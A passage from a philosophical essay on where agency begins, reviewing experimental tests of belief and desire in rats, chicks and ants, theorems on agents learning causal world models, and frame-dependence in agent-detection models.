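Burge, whose account of whole-organism agency excludes the reflex arc, set a stricter standard for perception. In *Origins of Objectivity* he distinguished perception from states that merely vary with a stimulus in a way useful to the organism. Perception requires constancies, which are capacities to pick out the same feature of the surroundings while the stimulation from it changes. For example, as a friend approaches, her image on the retina grows, but she still looks the same height. Burge also distinguished accuracy from usefulness. A rabbit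 that bolts at every rustle is usually wrong that a fox is there, but bolting may help it live longer.

The brainless frog comes closer to this standard than the knee jerk does, since its foot reaches an irritated patch of skin in many different positions. But even if its spinal cord represents where the patch is, that is different from representing what wiping will achieve.

### A belief and a desire

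In "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued that we should explain an animal's behaviour by its reasons only if experiments show that the behaviour depends on both a belief that the act causes a certain outcome and a desire for that outcome. To test for these representations of the outcome, an experimenter can try to change the belief and the desire separately and see whether the behaviour changes as it rationally should.

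Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that no single experiment can refute a claim about beliefs, because one can always revise some other assumption. They also thought the method neglected how animals live and evolved. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, replied that they had never relied on one decisive experiment. They worried that people will explain almost anything by reasons, even sunflowers turning to the light, unless scientists specify when to give up such explanations. They also pointed out that evolution can make behaviour look rational in an animal's usual surroundings even if no belief is involved. To test whether one is, an experimenter has to create a situation in which the act no longer has its usual effect.

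### Contingency degradation

Contingency degradation targets the belief that an act produces its outcome. It weakens the connection between the two while still rewarding the act as much as before. *Long-term effects of THC exposure on reward learning and motivated behavior* includes a typical version with rats.

1. Train the rat on two levers, one of which produces sweetened milk and the other grain pellets. On average, one press in twenty pays.
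2. For ten days, weaken one of the two connections. In the usual method, the experimenter also delivers that lever's food when the rat hasn't pressed.
3. Compare how often the rat presses each lever.

One can measure the connection by the difference that pressing makes:

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

At first, pressing raises the chance of a pellet in a given second from 0 to 0.05, so ΔP is 0.05. If the free pellets also arrive with probability 0.05 per second, ΔP falls to zero and the rat gains nothing by pressing. According to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, animals typically press less after such a change.

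A rat with free food might press less simply because it is busy eating, but that should reduce its pressing on both levers. If pressing instead falls mainly on the lever whose food has become free, the rat has distinguished between the two levers' connections to their foods.

However, this is close to the adaptation test, and a system can pass it without representing any particular outcome. DQN, for example, would eventually learn that pressing earns nothing. Its estimates arguably represent future points, and they can be wrong, but an estimate of 9 points doesn't specify which event will earn them.

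### Outcome devaluation

Outcome devaluation leaves the connection alone and changes how much the animal wants the outcome. The standard procedure has three steps:

1. Train hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Take the lever away. Let the rats eat pellets and then inject them with lithium chloride, which makes them ill. Control rats get the same pellets and injections, but at separate times. The first group comes to avoid the pellets.
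3. Return the lever, but deliver no pellets. Count the presses.

If pellets still arrived in the last step, the rat could press, taste one, and press less afterwards because the bad taste had weakened a simple link between lever and movement. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two facts it learned on separate occasions, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now disgusting. DQN would fail this test at first, because nothing that happened away from the lever would have changed its estimate of the value of pressing.

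*Investigating habits* describes an early experiment of this kind by Christopher Adams, who also varied the amount of training. Some rats made 100 rewarded presses before the devaluation and others made 500. The rats with 100 pressed less if illness had followed the pellets, but those with 500 pressed just as much as their controls. So the same movement may begin as an action aimed at food and become a habit.

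Dickinson argued in 1985 that well-trained rats become insensitive because they press so steadily that they no longer experience how changes in their pressing affect their rewards, not because of the amount of practice itself. He supported this with evidence that rats became insensitive after little training when their pressing was only weakly correlated with reward.

*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points out that in many studies animals remained sensitive to devaluation after extensive training. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, found that the outcome's control over pressing appeared to grow with training. Their rats could earn more food by pressing more, which may fit Dickinson's explanation.

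Researchers have found it hard to produce the change from action to habit in people. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) examined a version of the contingency test in which responding prevents the reward, in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. The test didn't reveal the habits that training should have produced.

An experimenter can also mistake goal-directed behaviour for a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) that this happens when the devaluation is too weak. Heyes and Dickinson give another example. Rats that had learned to work for sugar solution while hungry changed their behaviour when thirsty only if they had already tried the solution and food pellets while thirsty. Rats without that experience may have wanted a drink but not known that the solution would help.

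### Hershberger's chicks

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, reversed the normal effect of walking towards food. He tested 40 hungry chicks in a runway with a familiar food cup, starting when they were a few days old. A tracking device moved the cup in the same direction as the chick, and for half the chicks the cup moved twice as far as they did.

For some chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as far. If one of these chicks started 20 centimetres from the cup and walked 10 centimetres towards it, the gap would grow to 30 centimetres. If the chick walked 10 centimetres away instead, the cup would follow and the gap would shrink to 10. For the other chicks, the cup moved only half as far as they did, so they could still reach it by approaching, but had to walk farther than if it had stayed still. For half of each group only the cup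 moved, and for the rest everything the chick could see moved with it.

Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, and a trial counted as a success if the chick reached the food within a minute:

| What moved | Success when it moved twice as far as the chick | Success when it moved half as far |
|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 35% | 99% |
| The chick's visible surroundings, including the cup | 22% | 94% |

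On the last day, with the device switched off, all four groups succeeded in at least 96% of trials. The chicks could therefore walk to food, but while the device was on, most of them kept chasing a cup that retreated from them.

Heyes and Dickinson took this as evidence that chicks' approach to food doesn't come from a belief that approaching gets them to it. Allen and Bekoff replied that succeeding about 30% of the time might be enough to sustain the belief. In response, Heyes and Dickinson described a pigeon that pecked at a spot that signalled food, even though pecking cancelled the food. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, so food followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Pecking therefore returned because not pecking had brought food, which a belief that pecking brings food can't easily explain.

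This is a good reply for the pigeon, and the chicks give it some support. Those that chased only the cup improved at first and then got worse, although their successes should have taught them to walk the other way. But the chicks were very young, and failing to control a movement doesn't prove that an animal has a false belief. A person who draws while watching her hand in a mirror may know that some directions are reversed and still move the pencil the wrong way.

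One chick, No. 3, whose visible surroundings moved, found a way round the problem and succeeded in 54 of its last 60 trials. It sidestepped along the runway while looking at the wall above the cup, stopped when a piece of shiny tape was straight ahead, and lowered its head to eat. If it lowered its head too early or too late, it chased the cup like the others.

Hershberger didn't conclude that chicks lack intentions. He thought a chick selects what it wants to see looming larger, and its legs automatically make that happen as long as the feedback is normal. If so, the chick might represent the outcome it wants without representing how its steps produce that outcome. It would then fail the test for belief but could still have a real desire.

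### How accurate must a belief be?

Carey asked how accurate an animal's belief about a coming battle has to be before it counts as a representation. A single belief doesn't have to be accurate at all, because a completely false belief is still a belief. But over many occasions, the animal's beliefs must have some connection with the world. If a rat's supposed belief about pellets stayed the same whether its lever produced pellets, water or nothing, there would be no reason to say it was about pellets.

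In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley also holds that an animal's reasons are its own only if it can make mistakes. But she allows that an animal can have a reason in one context without being able to use it in others. A belief can therefore be usable only in some contexts, as well as partly wrong.

How accurate a belief needs to be also depends on what the animal uses it for. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a mathematical version of this idea: a system that does well under enough changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. "Learned" here means that someone who knew how the system would act under each change, and what it was trying to achieve, could work out the model.

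A betting game with invented numbers illustrates their method. A machine drops a ball to the right with probability *p* and otherwise to the left. The system bets on the side, and scores 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An outsider wants to find *p* by watching the bets. She tells the system that in a fraction *q* of rounds, chosen at random, she will force the ball to the left. The chance of a drop to the right is then (1 − *q*)*p*, and a perfect bettor switches from right to left once this falls below 1/2. If the switch comes at *q* = 0.375, she can calculate that:

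*p* = 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8

If the system can fall short of the best possible average by up to 0.1 points a round, it could switch anywhere from *q* = 0.31 to *q* = 0.44, because a wrong bet near the switching point lowers the average very little. Her estimate of *p* could then be anything from 0.73 to 0.89. Richens and Everitt call the shortfall "regret". They show that the model has no error when regret is zero, and that when regret is small, the largest possible error grows in proportion to it.

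The outsider can find causal relations in a similar way. Suppose a hidden setting controls both the ball and a lamp, and the system can see the lamp. A good bettor will ignore the lamp if the outsider turns it on by hand, but will use it if she changes the setting, because the lamp is then still informative. A system that bets well in both situations has distinguished a sign of the drop from its cause.

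The proof has several conditions:

- At least one change to the environment must make a different choice best.
- The system must do well under a very large set of changes, affecting every relevant part of the environment.
- It must know which change has occurred and respond without retraining.
- Its decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its score.

The theorem also excludes some finely balanced environments in which a part of the causal structure makes no difference to the best choice.

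These conditions rule out much of what animals do. A mouse that needs fifty rounds to discover that the cheese has moved is learning from the new arrangement, so its new rule doesn't show that it already had a model. The last condition also excludes the mouse, because its steps affect where it ends up. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to drop that condition, which mainly simplified their proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title describes a result without it, "Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation". Richens and Everitt also expected that a system that copes with fewer changes has learned only part of the causal model.

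So there is no single level of accuracy at which a state becomes a belief. Under these conditions, how accurate a system's model must be depends on how well the system performs and over how wide a range.

### Many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for systems whose actions do affect the environment. Here the environment stays the same and the goals vary. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals, and its depth *n* is the number of subgoals. The failure rate δ is the largest fraction by which the system's chance of success may fall below the best possible chance. If the best possible chance is 80% and δ is 0.25, the system must succeed at least 60% of the time.

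An observer can again infer the model from when the system switches goals. For example, a robot might push a stiff door that opens on 70% of tries. The observer lets it choose between two goals for its next ten pushes, either that the door opens at most *r* times or that it opens more than *r* times. An ideal robot pursues the second goal when *r* is 6, because that goal has a 65% chance of success, and the first when *r* is 7, because that one then has a 62% chance. From this switch, the observer can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time.

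For any action and any result, let *P* be the true probability and *P̂* the estimate obtained from the policy. If δ covers every goal up to depth *n*, then:

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.11 at a depth of 51 and 0.06 at a depth of 201. A system that succeeds at longer sequences must therefore encode more accurate probabilities. The proof assumes that the system can observe everything relevant, that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, and that every state can be reached from every other.

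The theorem as stated also assumes that the limit on failure holds for every goal up to depth *n*. This is demanding, but the proof needs it only for a small set of *n* goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that imperfect agents can't meet such a limit across all goals. It instead uses an agent's performance on goals that involve particular transitions to certify the accuracy of those transitions. Richens and colleagues had earlier tested agents in simulations with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but they could still recover a fairly accurate model from an agent if its average performance was good.

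The theorem does not cover systems that pursue only immediate results. To open a door with its next push, a robot needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover even partial information about these probabilities from an ideal agent of this kind. A reflex arc that only counteracts the present stretch has no longer-term goal, so the theorem gives no reason to credit it with a model.

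### A model that nobody uses

A model that someone can recover from a policy need not correspond to any state that produces the behaviour. If a ferry sails only at high water, an outsider could work out the local tides from its timetable, but the captain who follows the timetable may never think about tides. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

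To find out whether an internal state drives behaviour, an experimenter has to change that state. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment on a language model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to the position of the pieces. When they altered the pattern so that it no longer matched the actual game, the model predicted moves that would be legal in the altered position, even when that position was unlike any in its training.

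This is much better evidence of a representation than a model calculated from behaviour. But the pattern represents the current board, not what a move will achieve. To answer Carey's question in the same way, researchers would need to find and alter a state that links an action to its outcome.

### Reading the results

The table lists what each result supports, provided that the experimenter has ruled out the simpler explanations.

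| Test | What a pass supports | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Contingency degradation | The policy depends on the difference the act makes | A habit, or a change that the system hasn't detected |
| Outcome devaluation, with no outcome delivered in the test | The system connects the act with a particular outcome and with how much it now wants that outcome | A habit, a weak devaluation, or no chance to learn the outcome's new value |
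| Reversing the effect of approach | The system can learn a new relation between movement and result | No belief about that relation, or one that can't override an automatic movement |
| Good performance across many changes or goals | An outsider could recover a model from the policy | Very little, since a system with a good model may plan badly |
| Altering an internal state | That state guides behaviour as a representation would | The state plays no such part, or the experimenter altered the wrong one |

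When an animal fails the test, the result applies only to the behaviour tested. One of Adams's heavily trained rats could press a lever out of habit and still choose its route to food based on where it expects the food to be.

Grau's spinal rats came close to passing the first test, because their cords learned only when leg position controlled the shocks. Devaluation would be harder to arrange. An experimenter would have to make the shock matter less while the leg had no control over it, then see whether the rat still held its leg up when no shocks came. But uncontrollable shocks can block learning in the cord, so if the rat lowered its leg, that might only show that the treatment had disrupted the cord. Without such a test, the simpler explanation is that training strengthened a link between signals from the leg and the command to flex it.

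## Applying the tests to an ant's decision to fight

When an ant meets a stranger, it touches the stranger with its antennae and soon either tolerates it or attacks. Carey asked whether an ant attacks because something inside it represents a wish to keep its queen safe. Biologists know a good deal about what the ant detects and what makes it fight harder, but much less about whether any of this depends on what happens to the queen.

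### Telling nestmates from strangers

Waxy chemicals called cuticular hydrocarbons coat an ant's body. Each colony has its own mixture, and an ant compares the mixture on a stranger with a learned pattern, its template. In the simplest version, the ant follows this rule:

attack if *d* > θ

Here *d* is the difference between the other ant's odour and the template, and θ is the ant's threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nestmates differ from the template by 1 to 3 units and strangers by 4 to 9. An ant with a threshold of 3.5 makes no mistakes. If the threshold rises to 5, the ant lets some strangers in, and if it falls to 2, the ant bites some nestmates.

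Ants learn the template after they emerge as adults. *Neural Mechanisms and Information Processing in Recognition Systems* reports that newly emerged ants have almost no recognisable odour, so other colonies readily accept them. Researchers can rear young ants of different species together as one colony. Ants also keep updating the template as the colony's odour drifts. In the model of *Distributed nestmate recognition in ants*, each chemical cue has a weight, and experience shifts the boundary between nestmate and stranger. Familiar odours lose their effect, while repeated meetings with a hostile stranger can move the boundary. *Rapid Decision-Making with Side-Specific Perceptual Discrimination in Ants* suggests that prolonged exposure to an odour makes the receptors on the antennae less sensitive to it, so some of this adjustment may happen before any signal reaches the brain.

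Learning a template does not by itself pass the adaptation test, because a young ant learns how its nest smells whether or not attacking strangers does any good.

### What makes ants fight harder

**Nestmates.** Tanner (2006), in *Numerical assessment affects aggression and competitive ability*, studied *Formica xerophila*, an ant that does best when several workers attack an opponent together. According to Live Science's *Ants More Aggressive When in Gangs*, Colby Tanner kept some of these ants in crowded housing, where they constantly bumped into one another, and others in sparse housing. He then let them fight a rival species over food. The sides were always equal, either five against five or one against one, but the ants from crowded housing were more aggressive and killed more of their opponents. They died at the same rate as the ants from sparse housing.

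**Place and familiarity.** An opponent's own behaviour can affect a fight, so Tanner and Adler (2008), in *To fight or not to fight*, replaced some opponents with glass beads. They used a solvent to rinse the odour off rival ants, coated the beads with that odour, and scored whether an ant retreated from, ignored, inspected or attacked the bead. In the first year they ran 40 trials for each combination of ant, bead and place. Both species were more aggressive on their own territory than in a neutral arena, and more aggressive where they had something more valuable to defend. *F. xerophila* workers collected from trees attacked beads that smelled of unfamiliar rivals more often than beads that smelled of neighbours, but workers from the nest did not.

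**Age and past encounters.** Bert Hölldobler found that old weaver ant workers gather in nests near the edge of the territory, where they are the first to meet intruders. Newey, Robson and Crozier reported in 2010 that weaver ants were more aggressive towards neighbouring colonies than towards distant ones, the reverse of the bead results for *F. xerophila*. Familiarity can therefore make ants either more or less aggressive.

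**The size of the opposing force.** Hölldobler also described contests between colonies of the honeypot ant *Myrmecocystus mimicus*. Hundreds of ants gather, stretch their legs, raise their heads and abdomens, and drum on each other with their antennae, but they rarely injure each other. These tournaments can last for days if the colonies are well matched. If one colony is much stronger, it may raid the other's nest, kill the queen or drive her out, and carry off the young and the workers that store food in their bodies.

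An ant can respond to the balance of forces without seeing the whole tournament. If 200 ants from one colony mix evenly with 100 from another, about two-thirds of the ants that each one meets belong to the larger colony. An ant that mostly meets rivals could therefore behave differently from one that mostly meets nestmates, and the colony as a whole would retreat or advance at about the right time.

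**The queen.** Robert Vander Meer and Leeanne Alonso removed the queen from fire ant colonies that had only one. They reported in 2002 that the workers soon became less aggressive towards fire ants from other colonies and only inspected them, but remained highly aggressive towards other species. When queenless workers adopted a new queen, they became aggressive towards fire ants from other colonies again.

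### Four explanations

In all these cases, something other than the intruder's odour seems to affect how hard the ants fight. At least four kinds of mechanism could be responsible:

| Explanation | What determines how hard the ant fights |
|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | The intruder's odour, compared with a limit that never changes |
| Threshold tuned by experience | The same comparison, with a limit that earlier encounters have raised or lowered |
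| Estimate of winning | An internal state that stands for the chance of winning, and can be wrong |
| Representation of the queen's fate | An internal state that stands for what fighting will do for the queen, together with a desire for her to survive |

**Fixed threshold.** An ant whose threshold never changes can still fight more in some conditions than in others, because it may meet more intruders. *Chemical Defense by the Native Winter Ant* describes trials in which winter ants faced Argentine ants, an invasive species, with 20 ants in each trial. The winter ants defend themselves with a chemical secretion, and used it more when Argentine ants outnumbered them:

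| Winter ants | Argentine ants | Opponents per winter ant | Secretions per winter ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.0083 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 0.15 |

From the first row to the last, the number of opponents per winter ant rises 16-fold and the number of secretions about 18-fold. If encounters increase in proportion to opponents, an ant that secretes in a constant share of its encounters would produce nearly the same rise. The increase in secretions therefore may not mean that winter ants fight harder as their situation becomes more desperate. The middle row is higher than this rule predicts, but the counts are small, and the first row represents only about two secretions in 15 trials.

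Tanner and Adler's experiment with beads is better evidence against a fixed odour threshold. Ants attacked the same kind of bead more often on their own territory than in an arena. A bead can't fight back or bring nestmates, so the difference suggests that place matters as well as odour. But the ant could still be following a fixed rule with two inputs, just as a reflex arc can follow a fixed rule that takes account of posture.

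**Threshold tuned by experience.** To show that the rule itself changes, an experimenter should give two groups of ants different experiences of the same odour, then test them in the same conditions. A University of Freiburg team led by Mélanie Bey and Volker Nehring published such an experiment in 2024. According to Cosmos, black garden ants met either nestmates or ants from another colony for one minute a day on five days, and the ants that met strangers became more aggressive over that time. EcoWatch reports that in a later test against ants from one nest, ants that had already met members of that nest were more aggressive than the other groups.

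The team then made some rivals passive by cutting off their antennae. According to the press release on idw, a German science news service, ants were more aggressive towards nests they had known as aggressive than towards unknown nests, and less aggressive towards nests whose ants had always been passive.

Exposure alone can't explain both results. If an odour merely lost its effect through repetition, ants that had met aggressive rivals should also have become calmer. The ants must have learned something about how meetings with that odour turn out. If weaver ant neighbours fight more often, this might also explain why weaver ants are harsher to neighbours while *F. xerophila* is harsher to strangers, but the experiment didn't test either species.

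The black garden ants still didn't pass the full adaptation test. Whether the rivals were aggressive or passive didn't depend on what the test ants did, so the test ants could have learned what an odour predicts without learning what attacking achieves.

**Estimate of winning.** Tanner interpreted his results as showing that ants assess the size of their group. In the one-against-one fights, ants from the crowded housing behaved as though they had allies nearby, although they had none. If an internal state stood for "I have plenty of support", that state was false but still guided their behaviour, so it would meet the definition of a representation.

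But Tanner's results don't require such a state. Frequent contact with nestmates could temporarily lower an ant's threshold for fighting without anything inside the ant representing its chances of winning. *Brood as booty* staged contests between whole colonies of *Temnothorax rugatulus*, using the number of workers as a measure of fighting ability. Comparing larger and smaller colonies leaves the same doubt, because ants in a larger colony may also bump into one another more often.

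An experimenter could separate the two explanations by keeping odours and contacts the same and changing whether attacking works. She houses all the ants at the same density and has each one meet a rival of the same odour on a fine thread. For half the ants, she pulls the rival away as soon as the ant attacks. Each of these ants has a yoked partner, whose rival she pulls away at the same moments, whatever the partner does. She then tests every ant against the same free-moving rivals. If the ants whose attacks worked now attack sooner than their partners, the difference can't come from the odour or the amount of contact. She should also test a third group with no training, since Grau's experiments on spinal rats showed that uncontrollable events can affect later learning.

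Passing this test would be evidence that the ant has learned a value for attacking, but showing that it estimates its chances of winning would require a further test. An estimate should combine different kinds of evidence, so an ant that has often won should attack with fewer nestmates around it. No one seems to have published such an experiment with ants.

**Representation of the queen's fate.** An ant could estimate its chances of winning accurately without caring about the queen, for example if it fights for food. To test whether it fights for the queen, an experimenter has to keep the chance of winning the same and change what winning does for her.

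The fire ant experiment came closest, because Vander Meer and Alonso varied whether the workers had a queen to protect. But removing the queen also removed her chemical signals, and they proposed that a pheromone from the queen makes workers more sensitive to small differences in odour. That explains why workers without a queen grew tolerant of other fire ants, whose odour is similar to their own, but not of other species. A desire to protect the queen explains the pattern less well, since losing her would give the workers less reason to fight either kind of intruder. They might also have been protecting the young, however.

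Other evidence shows that workers can respond to a queen's chemicals without having learned anything about her. Moore and Liebig (2024), in *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus*, found that workers accepted eggs from highly fertile queens of their own species even if they had never encountered eggs before, so the queen's pheromone on the eggs seems to be enough for workers to accept them.

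Longer experiments are also harder to interpret because workers kept without a queen may start to lay eggs, and their behaviour could then change for reasons unrelated to defending anyone. In *Origin, behaviour, and genetics of reproductive workers in an invasive ant*, the queenless yellow crazy ants in the fighting tests had been without a queen for three to seven months.

A better experiment would keep the queen in the nest, in a side chamber behind a mesh through which the workers could still touch and smell her. Whenever a rival entered the main chamber, a gate to the side chamber would open after a minute unless the workers had driven the rival out. In a second, yoked colony, rivals would reach the queen just as often, regardless of how the workers fought. The experimenter would match the two colonies' opponents and win rates. If the workers came to fight harder only in the colony where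 fighting protected the queen, their rule would depend on what happened to her, and not just on her smell or their chance of winning.

Even this wouldn't establish a desire. A rival beside the queen causes alarm, and the workers might have learned to attack because past attacks had prevented alarm, much as the rats' spinal cords learned to hold up a leg. A devaluation test could rule out this explanation by making the queen matter less to the workers before the next attack, but it may be impractical with ants. There seems to be no published version of the gate experiment or this devaluation test.

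The existing experiments therefore support a threshold for fighting that depends on the situation and can change with experience. Tanner's results are compatible with ants estimating their chance of winning, but can be explained without assuming that they do. Nobody seems to have tried the experiments that could show that an ant's decision to fight depends on a representation of the queen's fate.

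### Why selection doesn't need the ant to care

Ants often die in defence of their nests, and it can be hard to believe that they do so without wanting to protect anything. Evolutionary theory explains how this is possible. According to a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, selection favours an inherited tendency to help relatives when:

*rb* > *c*

Here *b* is the number of extra offspring the relatives have because of the help, *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses, and *r* is relatedness, roughly the chance that a relative shares a given gene with the helper through common descent.

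Ant sisters can be unusually closely related. A male ant develops from an unfertilised egg and has only one set of chromosomes, so all his sperm are genetically identical. Full sisters therefore share everything they get from their father, which makes up half of their genes, and on average half of what they get from their mother:

*r* = (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75

Suppose a nest contains young queens, full sisters of a worker, who will die if intruders get in. If fighting reduces the worker's own offspring by an average of 0.3, selection favours fighting when it gives those sisters more than 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4 extra offspring between them. Most workers have few offspring or none, so this loss, *c*, is often close to zero and even a small benefit is enough. In the fights Tanner studied, the more aggressive ants did not die more often.

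The figure of 0.75 applies only if the queen mated with a single male. If she mated with two males who fathered equal numbers of daughters, the average relatedness between sisters falls to 0.5, and the benefit in the example has to exceed 0.6. When the worker protects the queen, *r* is also 0.5, because the queen is her mother.

Hamilton's rule has no term for what the worker wants or believes. A gene that lowers the attack threshold near the nest will spread if the extra attacks protect enough relatives, and so will a gene that makes workers value the queen's life, if it leads to the same attacks. The rule can explain why ants defend their queens, but we can't use it to determine which of these mechanisms they have.

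### Ants on stilts

There is much better evidence that ants represent something when they navigate. The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* searches for food on Saharan salt pans with few landmarks and then heads home in a nearly straight line. In "The Ant Odometer" (2006), Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested how it judges the distance home.

They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel from the nest to a feeder. When the ants had collected food and were ready to return, the researchers lengthened some ants' legs by gluing on stilts made of pig bristle, and shortened others' legs to stumps. They then released the ants in a parallel channel with no nest in it and recorded where each ant began to search for the entrance:

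| Legs on the way home | Distance walked before searching |
|---|---|
| Normal | 10.2 metres |
| On stilts | 15.3 metres |
| Stumps | 5.75 metres |

The ants on stilts walked about 50% too far, and those on stumps stopped a little over halfway. An ant that measures the outward journey in steps and takes about the same number home would make these errors, because leg length changes step length. The researchers then returned the ants to the nest, and when the ants later walked to the feeder and back on their altered legs, they searched at about the right distance, because their steps were now the same length in both directions.

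This result fits the definition of a representation well. An internal state stands for the distance home and determines when the ant stops walking, and the experimenters made it wrong by a predictable amount. (One could say, as with Dretske's magnetic bacteria, that the state correctly records the number of steps. But the ant uses it to find its nest, and for that purpose it was wrong.)

The stilts experiment refutes the general claim that ants are too simple to represent anything, but it doesn't show that the same ants, let alone other species, fight from a representation of what fighting will achieve. An ant 10 metres from its nest can't smell or see the entrance, so something inside it has to carry information about where the entrance is, whereas a fighting ant can respond directly to the intruder's odour on its antennae. The state that guides the ant home also concerns where the ant is,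 not what its next action will bring about. And nobody has yet made an ant's supposed belief about a battle or a queen false in a known direction and found the error in fighting that this predicts, as the stilts experiment did for walking.

### A wasp with a bad reputation

If an ant failed one of the tests above, many people would conclude that it was a small machine running a fixed routine. A story about a digger wasp encourages this conclusion. The wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to its burrow, goes inside to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the usual version, an experimenter repeated this 40 times and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made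 the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish", from the wasp's genus *Sphex*, for such mindless behaviour.

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the story to an experiment that the French naturalist Henri Fabre published in 1879. The popular version left out Fabre's test of a second colony of the same species. After two or three attempts, a wasp there dragged the cricket directly inside, and its neighbours soon did the same.

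Later researchers also got mixed results. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American wasp that pulled its prey straight in on the fifth attempt one day and after four removals the next. Gerard Baerends found that a related species repeated the routine up to 20 times before giving it up. In the largest test that Keijzer describes, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as 15 different positions. Twelve repeated the visit every time, ten broke out of the routine, five stopped looking for their prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

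The repetition may also be useful. Some wasps turn round inside the burrow so they can pull the prey in from the front, and skipping the visit would mean learning another way to turn. Brockmann thought prey dragged in backwards could easily get stuck. The same wasps can be flexible in other ways. Those Baerends studied looked after several nests at once, and inspecting a nest once affected how much food they brought to it for the rest of that day and even the next.

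Keijzer's history is a good reason to test ants from several colonies, and to repeat each test long enough for them to learn. In Fabre's tests, the first colony didn't change its routine but the second quickly learned to, so testing only one of them would have given a mistaken view of the whole species. Ants may also fail a test for an ordinary reason. In the gate experiment, workers might keep attacking after attacks had stopped protecting the queen because they almost never have a reason to hold back in a real nest.

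## Whether there is a correct answer about where agency begins

Each of the tests has depended on an earlier choice, such as whether posture is an input to the reflex, or whether the system is the ant or its colony. This seems to support Carey's doubt that questions like his have right answers. But his doubt could mean at least four things:

1. The answer depends on the frame, which is the set of choices an investigator makes before running a test: the system's boundary, the variables, and what counts as a goal or as adaptation.
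2. The boundary of agency is vague, so there are borderline cases between the clear ones.
3. The dispute is about a word. People agree on what the reflex does and use "agent" in different senses.
4. There is no fact at all, and no answer about any system is better than any other.

Only the fourth would make it pointless to look for a correct answer, and it doesn't follow from the others. Whether a church is on the left depends on which way one is walking, but someone walking north past it can still be wrong about which side it is on. No exact second divides day from night, but noon is still daytime. A question whose answer depends on the sense of a word can have a definite answer in each sense. In *Pragmatism* (1907), William James described campers arguing over whether a man had gone round a squirrel when he walked round a tree and the squirrel, on the trunk, kept the tree between them.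 James replied that he had if "round" meant passing to the squirrel's north, east, south and west, but not if it meant passing its front, sides and back.

Vagueness comes closest to implying the fourth claim, because there may be no fact about whether a borderline case is an agent. But that would affect only borderline cases, and someone would first have to show that the ant is one.

Carey's questions are of different kinds. Whether a spinal reflex is a policy is mostly a question about the word "policy", and a definition settles it. How accurate a belief has to be is a question about a vague boundary. Whether something inside the ant represents the queen's safety is an empirical question. Nobody seems to have run the experiments that could answer it, but that isn't evidence that it has no answer.

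### The thermometer

Kenton and colleagues gave an example of frame-dependence in an appendix to their own paper. A designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or not. The paper's algorithms label these three variables differently depending on which of them a modeller includes:

| Variables in the model | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correctness |
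|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Decision | Neither | Utility |
| Thermometer and correctness | Left out | Decision | Utility |
| Blueprint and thermometer | Decision | Utility | Left out |

Which variable looks like a decision, and which looks like a goal, can depend on what the modeller includes. Suppose a full model of a thermometer's design includes the designer's blueprint, the thermometer and whether its readings are correct. The designer would draw a different blueprint if she learned that the builders read blueprints by another convention, or that people measure temperature on another scale. The blueprint is therefore a decision, and correct readings are its purpose. A second modeller leaves out the blueprint and finds that a change of scale leads to a different thermometer, so the thermometer itself looks like a decision. A third leaves out correctness and finds that the designer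 adjusts the blueprint to get a particular kind of thermometer, so the thermometer looks like the goal.

The first two models don't contradict each other, because "the thermometer's mechanism" means different things in them. In the full model, it means how the builders turn a blueprint into a thermometer, which a new temperature scale doesn't change. In the second, it means the overall chance of getting each kind of thermometer, which includes the effect of the designer's work.

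The differences are also predictable. If a model omits a decision but keeps the variables it directly affects, the algorithms label those variables as decisions. If it omits a utility but keeps its direct causes, they label the causes as utilities. Everitt's description of the spinal reflex as a decision by evolution resembles the second model. If a modeller includes the reflex and survival but has no variable for selection, selection becomes part of the reflex's mechanism, and the reflex looks like a decision.

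All three models contain an agent with a goal. It would be more troubling if the choice of variables could make the agent disappear, and Kenton and colleagues accept that the level of detail may affect whether their algorithms find one. For example, the algorithms miss the mouse discussed by MacDermott and colleagues when the model omits the mouse's decision rule. But such a model cannot represent a change in that rule, so the algorithms' failure to find an agent is not evidence that the mouse isn't one.

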